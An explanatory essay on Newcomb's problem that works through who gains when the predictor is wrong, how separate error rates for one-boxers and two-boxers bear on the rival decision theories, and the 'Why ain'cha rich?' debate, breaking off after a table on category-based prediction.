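# Being mispredicted in one's favour in Newcomb's problem, and when it pays to be predictable

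## Newcomb's problem and the two kinds of wrong prediction

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when the outcome is uncertain. A person faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take the opaque box alone or take both, and keeps the contents. A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted this choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the person would take both. The person knows these rules but not the prediction.

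William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the problem. Robert Nozick introduced it to his fellow philosophers in a 1969 essay (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). Martin Gardner brought it to a wider public in his July 1973 *Scientific American* column, which drew so many letters that he passed them to Nozick for comment. Nozick's reply makes up most of Gardner's 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 favoured taking only the opaque box, 37 favoured taking both, 5 proposed some form of cheating, and 17 held that the situation or the predictor was impossible.

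One-boxing means taking only the opaque box, and two-boxing means taking both. Most of the argument since 1969 has been over which choice is rational. Two related questions are who gains from the predictor's mistakes and whether a chooser can cause a profitable one.

### The order of events

The order of events matters a good deal for that question, and the statistician Radford Neal (2026) sets it out in detail in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. A participant first spends a short while in an examination room, where the predictor may take any harmless measurements, from height and head size to details of the brain. The predictor may also know something of the participant's history. After the participant leaves, the predictor makes its prediction and either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and nobody can change the contents after that. The participant then enters a deliberation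 room, with ample time and with pencil and paper, and is free to reconsider any earlier view before choosing.

Neal considers it essential that the participant has time to think *after* the boxes are filled. Thinking done before the prediction might causally influence it, and the puzzle would lose its point. He also rules out a predictor that sees the future directly, and he assumes that nobody plays to build a reputation for later rounds. A wrong prediction therefore means only that the predictor drew a conclusion from what it could observe up to a certain moment, and the participant then did something else.

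### Who gains from a mistake

The opaque box may hold a large sum, M ($1,000,000), and the transparent box always holds a small sum, K ($1,000). Two possible forecasts and two possible choices give four outcomes.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooser one-boxes** | M = $1,000,000 (forecast right) | $0 (forecast wrong) |
| **Chooser two-boxes** | M + K = $1,001,000 (forecast wrong) | K = $1,000 (forecast right) |

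In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. The dominance argument is that taking both boxes therefore yields more whatever is in the opaque box. Nozick also arranged the same four sums by whether the predictor was right or wrong, and in that arrangement neither act pays more in both cases. When the prediction is right, the one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and the two-boxer gets $1,000. When it is wrong, the one-boxer gets nothing and the two-boxer gets $1,001,000.

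The second arrangement shows that only a two-boxer can profit from a wrong prediction. Someone who one-boxes gets M if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the error costs them M. Someone who two-boxes gets K if the prediction is right and M + K if it is wrong, so they gain M from the error. The small sum K doesn't affect either difference, so the result holds for any positive M.

A *favourable error* is a wrong prediction that leaves the chooser richer than a correct one would have. In Newcomb's problem, this happens only when the predictor expects one-boxing and the chooser takes both boxes. An *unfavourable error* leaves the chooser poorer than a correct prediction would have, and happens when the predictor expects two-boxing and the chooser takes one box. A person who takes one box therefore cannot profit by fooling the predictor, and does best when predicted correctly.

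Several of Gardner's correspondents hoped to win the top sum by doing their best to resolve to take one box while the predictor could still detect it, then changing their minds at the last minute. Nozick replied that they "gave the predictor too little credit". A predictor that can detect their resolve may well also detect their hope of changing their minds. Compared with a correctly predicted one-boxer, someone who succeeds with this plan gets only $1,000 more, while someone who tries it and fails gets $999,000 less.

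### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

The two kinds of error affect different people, so they need separate rates. Let *a* be the share of one-boxers, and *b* the share of two-boxers, whom the predictor expects to one-box. Unfavourable errors then happen to one-boxers at the rate 1 − *a*. Favourable errors happen to two-boxers at the rate *b*, which is therefore the rate that matters to anyone hoping to gain from a mistake. A perfect predictor has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

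Accounts of the problem often give just one number, such as "99 per cent accurate". That is harmless if the predictor is equally good with both groups, which Neal usually assumes for simplicity. If its accuracy is R for everyone, then *a* = R and *b* = 1 − R. Without that assumption, *b* can be almost anything for a given overall accuracy. Neal summarises this objection, which comes from Isaac Levi's article *Newcomb's many problems*, first published in 1975. Levi took "highly accurate" to mean that the predictor is right in nearly all cases overall. If far more people make one choice than the other, a predictor can meet that standard and still often be wrong about the people who make the rarer choice.

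A predictor can be highly accurate overall without any skill at telling one-boxers from two-boxers. Suppose that 1,000 people play and 990 of them one-box. A predictor that writes "one box" every time, without looking at anyone, is 99 per cent accurate, but *a* and *b* are both 1, so all ten two-boxers get $1,001,000. If 990 of the 1,000 two-box instead, and the predictor writes "two boxes" every time, its accuracy is again 99 per cent, but *a* and *b* are both 0, so the ten one-boxers get nothing.

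If a share *q* of the players one-box, the overall accuracy is *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*). When *q* is close to 1, the second term is close to 0, so the overall accuracy provides almost no information about *b*. When the two groups are of equal size, the overall accuracy is (1 + *a* − *b*)/2, so an accuracy of 99 per cent means that *a* − *b* = 0.98. This still does not determine either rate, since the predictor might have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.02, or *a* = 0.98 and *b* = 0.

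Levi concluded that the problem as usually stated has no determinate solution. Neal replies that it is natural to require high accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers separately, because that measures the predictor's skill regardless of the mix of people. This seems right as a repair to the statement of the problem, but it is less help to someone who has only a track record to go on. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, which made the puzzle a standard topic on the forum LessWrong, the predictor is a superintelligence called Omega that has been right on all 100 observed occasions, with both one-boxers and two-boxers. The essay does not give the number of two-boxers. If there had been only three, a predictor that was merely guessing about two-boxers (*b* = 1/2) would still have had a one in eight chance of being right about all of them.

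### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

A person who is hard to predict may be someone nobody can read, someone who acts at random, or someone everybody gets wrong. Ordinary speech doesn't distinguish these three cases, which affect *a* and *b* differently.

A chooser is *unpredictable*, in the strict sense, when the predictor is right about them only half the time, no better than chance. So *a* is 1/2 for an unpredictable one-boxer, and *b* is 1/2 for an unpredictable two-boxer. Such a chooser need not be undecided. They may have made up their mind years ago and given no sign of it, so that only the predictor is uncertain. In his reply to Gardner's readers, Nozick pointed out that even full determinism would not guarantee predictability, because events might follow fixed laws that no computation can work through in advance.

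Whether someone chooses *at random* depends on how the act comes about. A person who lets a fair coin decide is unpredictable in the strict sense if the predictor cannot foresee the toss. But a random choice can still be largely predictable. If someone uses a device that selects one-boxing nine times in ten, a predictor that knows the odds can forecast one-boxing and be right nine times in ten. The predictor can also respond to the randomising itself. In Nozick's version, it leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random.

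A chooser is *misleading*, rather than just unpredictable, if the predictor gets them wrong more often than right. *Newcomb's Paradox*, a page on the teaching site Brilliant, allows for this possibility by letting the predictor's accuracy fall below one half. A misleading two-boxer has *b* above 1/2 and does very well. A misleading one-boxer has *a* below 1/2 and usually gets nothing.

Misleading behaviour is in one respect the opposite of unpredictable behaviour, because it is regular enough to forecast. If a predictor is wrong about somebody nine times in ten, anyone who knows this can forecast that person's choices with 90 per cent accuracy by reversing the predictor's forecasts. A predictor that discovers its mistakes can therefore correct them, at least until the chooser adapts. Reversing the forecasts doesn't help with an unpredictable chooser, because forecasts that are wrong half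 the time are still wrong half the time when reversed.

### What the main decision theories recommend

Whether someone would want to take both boxes depends on their theory of rational choice. Much of the disagreement is about whether a theory should evaluate the single act of choosing or the person's *disposition*, meaning what they are set to do when the choice comes.

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), a person chooses the act whose effects are best, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The choice cannot influence what is in the opaque box, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes. Nozick supported this reasoning with a medical case. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene that kills people in their middle thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The man would slightly prefer an academic career to professional baseball.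 Choosing baseball would be evidence that he lacks the gene, but it would not change his genes, and Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to give up the academic life for that reason. Defenders of CDT accept that they will probably leave with $1,000. James Joyce, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, imagines a two-boxer who admits she would be better off as the type of person who refuses the $1,000, but who still thinks that taking it is right whatever type one is. Yudkowsky also notes that even causal decision theorists would bind themselves to one-boxing if they could do so before the predictor examined them, because the commitment would then *cause* the predictor to fill the box.

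Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), a person should choose the act that would be the best news, judged by probabilities conditional on the act. Here those probabilities are the rates *a* and *b*. A one-boxer can expect *a*M and a two-boxer K + *b*M. With *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.01 that comes to $990,000 against $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. One-boxing remains the better choice under EDT even with a much less accurate predictor (many of Gardner's readers put the cutoff at an accuracy of .5005), but this depends on the gap between the two rates. Against the lazy predictor that writes "one box" for everybody, an evidential decision theorist also takes both boxes.

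A newer family of theories starts from the chooser's decision procedure. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) proposed an early version, which recommends one-boxing. Under its successor, *functional decision theory* (FDT), people choose as if they were settling the output of their decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts it. The Alignment Forum's entry *Newcomb's Problem* explains that, in theories of this kind, the procedure's output affects both the act and Omega's forecast of it, so a person who reasons this way prefers the output to be one-boxing. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT) also recommends one-boxing. It selects the policy that would have been best from a standpoint before any evidence came in, and a policy of one-boxing earns the million from a predictor that anticipates policies. Both arguments need the forecast to depend on how the chooser decides, so they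 would give no reason to leave the $1,000 behind if the predictor went by shoe size.

These theories disagree about what to choose, but only money counts in the problem, so adherents of all of them would prefer $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. Two questions remain. Can a chooser, human or program, cause a favourable error by appearing to be a one-boxer at the time of the prediction and then taking both boxes? And does someone who is hard to predict ever do better than someone who is easy to predict?

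## A predictable one-boxer against an unpredictable two-boxer

Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box for a fixed share *a* of one-boxers and a fixed share *b* of two-boxers, and nobody can change those shares by trying. We can then calculate whether an unpredictable two-boxer does better than a predictable one-boxer. Philosophers who disagree about which choice is rational can accept the result.

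### What each chooser can expect

A one-boxer expects *a*M, and a two-boxer, who always gets K as well, expects *b*M + K. The one-boxer is ahead when *a*M > *b*M + K. Dividing by M gives the condition

*a* − *b* > K/M.

With the usual sums, K/M is 0.001, so the predictor only has to fill the box for one-boxers a little over a tenth of a percentage point more often than for two-boxers.

David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, stated the same condition in terms of average accuracy. The predictor's accuracy, averaged over the two choices, is (1 + *a* − *b*)/2. It exceeds (1 + K/M)/2, or .5005, exactly when *a* − *b* exceeds K/M. Lewis called this "not a very high standard of reliability". He also noted that K/M is strictly a ratio of values, not dollars, so it may be somewhat above 0.001 for people who value each additional dollar less than the last.

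A two-boxer whom the predictor reads correctly only half the time (*b* = 1/2) can expect $501,000. That is far more than the $1,000 that a perfectly predicted two-boxer gets, but a one-boxer expects more if *a* is above 50.1 per cent. A one-boxer whom the predictor reads correctly 50.2 per cent of the time expects $502,000, and at 65 per cent they expect $650,000.

The two-boxer fares worse against a one-boxer whom the predictor reads correctly 90 per cent of the time, and who therefore expects $900,000. To do better, a two-boxer needs *b* above 0.899, which means the predictor must take them for a one-boxer about nine times in ten. They would have to mislead the predictor, not just be unpredictable. In general, an unpredictable two-boxer can beat a perfectly predictable one-boxer only if K is more than half of M.

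### How readable each chooser should want to be

If *r* is the share of correct forecasts about a particular person, a one-boxer expects *r*M and a two-boxer expects (1 − *r*)M + K.

| Predictor is right about the person | One-boxer expects | Two-boxer expects |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 65% | $650,000 | $351,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
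| 10% | $100,000 | $901,000 |
| Never | $0 | $1,001,000 |

Each percentage point of accuracy is worth $10,000 to a one-boxer and costs a two-boxer the same amount. If the predictor's accuracy falls from 65 to 50 per cent for both, the two-boxer's expectation rises from $351,000 to $501,000 and the one-boxer's falls from $650,000 to $500,000. One-boxers should therefore want to be predicted accurately, while two-boxers gain from being unpredictable and would gain at least as much again from being reliably mispredicted.

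At 50 per cent accuracy, the expected payoff from two-boxing is exactly K higher than from one-boxing. If the predictor does no better than chance on someone, whichever choice they make, then *a* = *b*, and even evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes. Lewis noted more generally, in a footnote, that the two conceptions of rationality do not clash below the threshold. Unpredictability therefore removes the evidential reason for one-boxing, but it also limits the person's expected winnings to $501,000. Anyone who could decide before the prediction whether to be a predictable one-boxer or an unpredictable two-boxer would expect more money as the one-boxer, provided the predictor identifies one-boxers correctly more than 50.1 per cent of the time.

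### A smaller prize

The one-boxer's large margin depends on M being a thousand times K. Neal notes that some versions of the problem cut the ratio to 100 or 10, perhaps because people are more likely to value each dollar equally when the prize is smaller. With M = $10,000 and K = $1,000, the one-boxer expects more than the two-boxer when *a* − *b* > 0.1. An unpredictable two-boxer expects $6,000, so a one-boxer needs the predictor to be right about them more than 60 per cent of the time. At 65 per cent the one-boxer is still ahead, with $6,500. A one-boxer at 90 per cent expects $9,000. To beat that, a two-boxer needs *b* above 0.8, which still means misleading the predictor more than 80 per cent of the time.

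The thresholds are lower if the predictor is equally accurate with everyone. Setting *a* = R and *b* = 1 − R turns the condition into 2R − 1 > K/M, or R > (1 + K/M)/2. That is 50.05 per cent for the usual sums and 55 per cent when M is ten times K, compared with 50.1 and 60 per cent against an unpredictable two-boxer. The thresholds fall because a rise in R both helps the one-boxer and hurts the two-boxer, whereas the predictor's accuracy with an unpredictable two-boxer stays at chance however good it becomes with other people.

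Nozick doubted that such thresholds describe what people would do. In his 1969 essay he presumed that if the predictor were right with a probability of only .6, "each of us would choose to take what is in both boxes". At that accuracy a one-boxer expects $600,000 and a two-boxer $401,000. Neal, who himself recommends two-boxing at such accuracies, thinks Nozick was mistaken and that many people would take one box. Both are giving impressions of how people would behave, though Neal points out that philosophers often discuss the problem with a predictor that is only 90 per cent accurate, and that the argument from average winnings applies equally well at 51 per cent.

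Someone who one-boxes when the predictor is 99 per cent accurate but not when it is 60 per cent accurate must therefore have some further reason, and Neal suggests one. If a predictor is right about 90 per cent of people, a chooser may suspect that some unusual trait puts them among the other 10 per cent. This is harder to believe when the predictor is right about 99.99 per cent. Someone with good evidence that they are hard to read should use the predictor's accuracy rates for people like themselves, which may fall below the threshold even if the general rates are well above it.

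### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long used these averages to argue that one-boxing is rational. Lewis (1981), a two-boxer, reported their taunt in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*: if two-boxers are so smart, why aren't they rich? In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, Ahmed and Price (2011) base the challenge on people's ability to know in advance which acts have the better return. Brian Weatherson (2024) sets out their reasoning in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* One-boxing has the higher average return, and everyone can see that it does, so it foreseeably does better than two-boxing. Causal decision theory therefore commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option. Ahmed and Price conclude that the rational choice is to one-box.

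Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because when they chose, "there were no millions to be had". The predictor had reserved the money for people it expected to choose irrationally, which Lewis called "pre-rewarding" because it happens before anyone acts. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking the other one as well adds $1,000. On this view, the averages compare two kinds of people, who mostly find different sums in front of them, rather than the two acts open to any one person.

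In *Riches and Rationality*, J. Dmitri Gallow presents the disagreement as a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes, after both have met a predictor that is 90 per cent reliable. They agree to judge a choice by its average return over many repetitions, but disagree about which repetitions to count. These are the four averages at issue.

| | Box full 90% of the time, as one-boxers find it | Box full 10% of the time, as two-boxers find it |
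|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| **Two-boxing** | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares $900,000 with $101,000 because those are the returns she and Chloe should each expect given their own choices. Chloe thinks a fair comparison must give both people the same opportunities, so she compares the figures within a column, where two-boxing is always $1,000 ahead. She eventually concludes that rationality shows in the wealth a person creates over the long run, not in the wealth they end up with. Neither woman is in the position of the misleading two-boxer, whose return is $901,000 because the predictor fills the box as often as it does for a one-boxer and she still takes both.

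In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Ian Wells (2019) defends Chloe's side with a parallel case called Bluecomb. A reliable observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it judges that a person has blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue becomes much richer, but nobody would infer that it was wise to leave $1,000 behind each time. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan to look for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. People with the property often get the chance of a million, and people without it seldom do. He thinks this explains the gap in wealth better than the supposed rationality of one-boxing.

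Bluecomb shows that the richer group need not be the one that chose well, but it's less clear that the neural property is like eye colour in the relevant way. People know their eye colour before they choose, so they learn nothing new about it from their choice, and Wells notes that evidential decision theory recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb for this reason. In Newcomb's problem the choice is still evidence about the box, and the two theories differ on whether that evidence should guide the choice.

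### What one-boxers answer

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, grant that somebody can always construct a problem that rewards a bad theory. A predictor might give money only to people who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make choosing alphabetically a good theory. Such a predictor rewards a particular way of *reaching* a decision, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to which decision it expects, and fills the box for anyone it expects to one-box, whatever their reasons. They conclude that Newcomb's problem "punishes two-boxers" rather than rational agents.

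This is a good answer to the complaint that the predictor discriminates against a theory, but it doesn't remove Lewis's objection about timing. On the causal account, a person's choice can't affect what the predictor has already put in the box. Functional decision theorists deny that this settles the matter, because they treat the choice and the forecast as depending on the same decision procedure.

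Ahmed argues differently in a 2014 book, which the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses in his blog post *Why ain'cha rich?*. Ahmed concedes that two-boxing is best given the chooser's situation, but thinks this "looks beside the point". If people played the game repeatedly, those who paid attention to what would happen if they acted otherwise would consistently end up poorer than those who ignored it, and he counts that as overwhelming evidence against paying attention to it. Schwarz answers that practical rationality is about making the best of one's situation, and that a two-boxer who left with $1,000 was choosing between $1,000 and nothing.

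*Two-boxing is irrational* argues against the causal position by asking what a two-boxer is trying to achieve. Someone who has decided to take both boxes can't say they aim to end up with the most money, since they expect $1,000 and believe that if they one-box they will almost certainly get a million. Their only remaining aim is to get more than they *would* get by taking one box. According to the paper, such an aim justifies an act only if it serves some plainer aim that doesn't mention what would have happened otherwise.

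The paper's example is a man obsessed with making more on every deal than his business rival would have made in his place. He believes the rival would have made a million on the present deal, so he has the plain aim of making more than a million, which rules out an easy deal worth $900,000. The committed two-boxer believes that the opaque box is empty and that one-boxing would therefore have brought nothing, so the corresponding plain aim is to get more than nothing. But the two-boxer cannot deny that they will get more than nothing if they one-box, so this aim gives no reason to prefer two boxes. The paper accepts that a two-boxer can avoid this conclusion by rejecting its principle about aims. A causal decision theorist has every reason to reject that principle, since causal decision theory ranks acts by what would happen if one performed them.

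*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* questions the claim that two-boxers never had an opportunity to get more. In a Frankfurt case, a standard example in the philosophy of free will, someone acts for their own reasons, but a hidden intervener would have made them do the same thing if they had wavered. Advocates of these cases typically hold that the intervener removes the person's opportunity to do otherwise. According to the paper, anyone who accepts this can't also defend two-boxers by saying they had no opportunity to get more.

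### Lewis's standoff

Lewis had hoped both sides could agree that, whatever rationality turns out to be, a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich. He tested the idea by imagining that the predictor instead fills the box only for people it expects to make whichever choice is irrational according to evidential decision theory. If *a* and *b* stand for the chooser's own estimates, there are three possibilities, and each leads to a contradiction.

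- If *a* − *b* is below 0.001, evidential decision theory condemns one-boxing. The predictor then fills the box for one-boxers, which puts *a* near 1 and *b* near 0, so *a* − *b* is far above 0.001.
- If *a* − *b* is above 0.001, the theory condemns two-boxing. The predictor fills the box for two-boxers, and *a* − *b* is close to −1.
- If *a* − *b* is exactly 0.001, the theory condemns neither choice. The predictor never fills the box, so *a* and *b* are both close to 0 and the required gap has gone.

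No predictor can carry out this policy, because evidential decision theory recommends any choice that people expect to bring a large enough reward. An evidential decision theorist can therefore consistently deny that riches ever predictably go to the irrational, while a causal decision theorist can consistently say that they sometimes do. Lewis called this a standoff.

### Cases in which evidential decision theorists end up poorer

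Several philosophers have since tried to turn the taunt against evidential decision theorists. Frank Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2007), as summarised by Schwarz, describes a bet on baseball. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 per cent of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the bet, a perfect predictor tells the person whether they will win it. An evidential decision theorist backs the Red Sox either way, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. Such a person loses 70 cents a game on average, while a causal decision theorist backs the Yankees and gains 70 cents.

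Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and averages over the wrong population of acts. According to Schwarz, Ahmed replies that "foreseeable" has to mean foreseeable on the evidence the person has when they choose. Someone who has just heard that their bet will win can foresee a larger gain from the Red Sox.

Wells looked for a case in which nobody could complain of unequal opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. A person may take the box free, for an average gain of $1,000, or buy it for $3,000, for an average loss of $2,000. A predictor then forecasts whether the person will buy. If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the person to take it free, the predictor turns a light on. If the box holds the invoice and the predictor expects the person to buy it, the predictor turns the light off. In the other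 two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light. The person can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

With a perfect predictor, an evidential decision theorist who looks at the light will buy the box whether the light is on or off. When it is on, buying is certain to net $3,000, while taking the box free gains about $2,667 on average. When it is off, buying loses about $3,667 on average, while taking the box free is certain to lose $4,000. Because they can foresee this expensive mistake, they pay the $2,000 fee, take the box free and lose an average of $1,000 a round. A causal decision theorist looks, takes the box free either way and gains an average of $1,000 a round.

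According to Weatherson, Ahmed replies that the two theorists don't begin in equivalent situations, because each knows which theory they will follow at the later stage. Weatherson doubts that this complaint is fair, because in Newcomb's problem too, the two-boxer expects an empty box and the one-boxer a full one. If differences of this kind disqualify a comparison, they also disqualify the original argument.

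Weatherson's own example avoids the complaint, and in it Chooser earns more by not revealing how a coin landed. Chooser sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". Demon, who has very reliably predicted Chooser's plan but has not seen the coin, hears the announcement and guesses heads or tails. On heads, every theory recommends "Up", which pays 40 units if Demon guesses heads and 400 if Demon guesses tails. On tails, an evidential decision theorist says "Down". Demon can then infer the result from either announcement, so the evidential decision theorist reliably gets 40 units on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. A version of causal decision theory that Gallow has defended recommends "Up" on tails as well. Demon then learns nothing from the announcement and guesses at random, and Chooser averages 127 units.

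The result depends on the 400-unit prize. If the prize were below 60 units, the evidential decision theorist would have the higher average. Yet the two theories differ only in what they recommend on tails, and the size of the prize does not affect either recommendation. Weatherson concludes that evidential decision theorists cannot coherently appeal to average riches. He leaves open whether proponents of a different type of theory, such as functional decision theory, can do so.

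Schwarz thinks the argument begs the question whoever uses it. An average is relevant only if everyone in it faced the same choice, and the rival theories disagree about what makes two choices the same. Ahmed groups people by what they know when they choose, while Schwarz groups them by every relevant fact outside their control, including what is in the box. One-boxers do better under Ahmed's grouping and two-boxers under Schwarz's, and Schwarz admits he has no neutral argument for his own. His objection seems right about the single act of choosing.

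### Averages and dispositions

The averages are much less controversial as a guide to what sort of person to be. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz thinks nobody can rationally *decide* to one-box once the boxes are in place, but still accepts that people who know the prediction is coming should commit themselves to one-boxing if they can. Comparing *a*M with *b*M + K is the right calculation for that decision on every theory.

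Schwarz is more sceptical about committing oneself with no particular predictor in view. In his case Newcomb's Revenge, a demon predicts what a person would do in the original problem and fills the opaque box only for those who would two-box there. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, so people committed to one-boxing in the original get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. If the predictors are perfect and a person faces only these two problems, a commitment to one-boxing earns more on average only if more than about 50.03 per cent of the encounters are with the original. Schwarz sees no reason to think that either problem is more likely than the other. One reader replied that people assess one another's trustworthiness all the time and reward those they trust, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare.

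## A person with a one-boxer's record who takes both boxes

The calculations so far took the rates *a* and *b* as given. A predictor with no special powers could achieve useful rates by grouping people by background and past behaviour, then forecasting that each person will do what most of their group does. It makes the same forecast for everyone in a group, so it regularly fills the box for people who go on to take both. Someone with a one-boxer's record therefore seems well placed to take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

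### How sorting people can predict their choices

Neal thinks that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating a participant's thoughts, but that sorting people into categories would be enough for moderate accuracy and is possible with present-day methods. He argues that groups of people differ on average in most things, from fondness for popcorn to skill at backgammon, so it would be a coincidence if they did not also differ in how often they one-box. One of his example categories is people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. These four traits and their opposites produce 16 categories. A trait can help with prediction even if it doesn't influence the choice. Height probably has little effect on anyone's reasoning, but a shorter person is more likely to be a woman, and women and men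 may choose differently.

The predictor also needs to know what share of each category one-boxes. It can't just ask, because people's answers to hypothetical questions often differ from what they really do. Neal's unscrupulous predictor instead takes a sample of people from each category, tells them that they face a predictor with a certain accuracy, and supports the lie with false evidence, perhaps by bribing people to say that it predicted them correctly. Then it counts their choices. If those choices would not allow the accuracy it claimed, it tries a lower figure on new people, and continues until it can achieve the accuracy it claims and so can tell participants the truth.

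In one of Neal's numerical examples, 80 per cent of the population belong to a category in which only 5 per cent one-box. The other 20 per cent belong to a category in which 55 per cent do. If the predictor always forecasts the majority choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73.3 per cent of one-boxers and 89.4 per cent of two-boxers, so *a* = 0.733 and *b* = 0.106. Neal wants equal accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers, which the predictor can achieve by randomising. If it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9 per cent of people in the larger one, it correctly predicts 77 per cent of each.

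More traits should allow better forecasts, but 20 yes-or-no traits produce more than a million categories, too many for the predictor to sample each one properly. Neal suggests using a simple statistical model to estimate how likely each person is to one-box. The predictor can then group people by that estimate into bands, such as 0 to 10 per cent and 10 to 20 per cent, and check the bands against a fresh sample.

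There is a little evidence that past choices would help with prediction. In a 1992 experiment that Neal discusses, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a series of prisoner's dilemmas, in which each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They then presented a Newcomb problem with small stakes and falsely claimed that a program had predicted each person's choice from their earlier answers. Afterwards, they found a simple rule based on those answers that would have correctly predicted 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because Shafir and Tversky chose it using the same 40 people. But the figures imply a gap between *a* and *b* of 0.41, far above the 0.001 that one-boxers need.

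### Who gets the extra thousand

If a category contains 1,000 people with similar records and 800 of them one-box, a predictor that goes by the majority fills all 1,000 boxes. The 800 one-boxers get $1,000,000 each and the 200 two-boxers get $1,001,000 each. The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, but within this category it does no better than the lazy predictor that writes "one box" for everybody, and *a* and *b* are both 1.

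Neal studies the extreme version, in which the whole population forms a single category, and calls it the impersonal Newcomb problem. If anyone in that problem finds a million dollars, everyone does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. The question "Why ain'cha rich?" is therefore no objection to two-boxing there.

Most of the two-boxers' money in these examples comes from belonging to the right category. Taking both boxes adds only $1,000. A person who wants to exploit the predictor should therefore first try to get into a category whose boxes are full. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians, who have all read *Peer Gynt*, and Italians, who have all read *The Divine Comedy*. The predictor might use church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores, and the townspeople don't know which. If someone discovered before the prediction that the predictor fills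 the box for people who have borrowed *Peer Gynt*, they could borrow it and later take both boxes. Causal decision theory would support borrowing the book, because the loan would cause the predictor to fill the box.

This trick works only if few people use it. Once most people who borrow *Peer Gynt* do so to get the money, most borrowers will take both boxes, and a predictor with up-to-date figures will leave the opaque box empty for all of them. The trick also works only if the predictor relies on something as easy to change as a library record.

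### Switching at the last moment

A predictor that goes by character is harder to exploit. Pruss (2025), in *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing*, nevertheless argues that people who know they have a one-boxer's character should take both boxes. The predictor in his example is highly accurate but fallible. Such a person can infer that the predictor expected them to one-box, so both boxes contain money and they should take both. They may also predict that they won't. Pruss sees nothing unusual in this, since people often foresee that they will fail to do the rational thing. A person who knows they have a two-boxer's character can infer that the opaque box is empty, and should also take both. Pruss concludes that principles in favour of one-boxing are unstable, because acting on them becomes irrational once people learn that they are firmly committed to them, and that principles in favour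 of two-boxing do not have this problem.

A prisoner's dilemma among people sorted by character produces the same temptation. Suppose a very accurate algorithm uses years of observations to put cooperators in one group and defectors in another. Each person then cooperates or defects without talking to the rest of their group. If everyone in a group cooperates, each gets $100. If only some defect, the defectors get $200 each and the cooperators get nothing. If everyone defects, nobody gets anything.

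Someone in the cooperators' group can get $200 instead of $100 by defecting, and someone in the defectors' group loses nothing by it. If people can act against their whole past at the last minute, the best plan seems to be to behave as a perfect cooperator until the sorting is over and then defect. But if everyone can do that and wants the money, the algorithm should classify everyone as a defector, and then nobody gets anything. Unlike taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, this switch also takes money from other participants, because a single defector reduces every cooperator's payoff to zero.

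Nozick's reply to Gardner's readers, that a good predictor may well detect such a plan, applies here too. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, extend it to someone who has sincerely convinced herself that she will one-box. They argue that there would still be signs beforehand that she would switch, so their predictor, Cassandra, would be right 99 per cent of the time even if everyone tried this. They compare a decision to a golf swing. The ball has left the club before the follow-through, but a golfer who intends to skip the follow-through will hit the ball badly. They conclude that there "simply is no reliable means to obtain $1,001,000".

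The category of 1,000 people shows how this could work without an oracle. Suppose that 250 of them have read an argument for switching at the last moment, and 180 of those readers take both boxes. Of the 750 who have not read it, only 20 take both. A predictor that doesn't record what people read still fills every box. One that does record it treats the readers as a separate category and leaves all their boxes empty, because 72 per cent of them take both, but still fills the boxes of the other 750.

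| | One-boxers with a full box | Two-boxers with a full box |
|---|---|---|
| **One category of 1,000** | 800 of 800 (*a* = 1) | 200 of 200 (*b* = 1) |
| **Readers separated from the rest** | 730 of 800 (*a* = 0.9125) | 20 of 200 (*b* = 0.1) |

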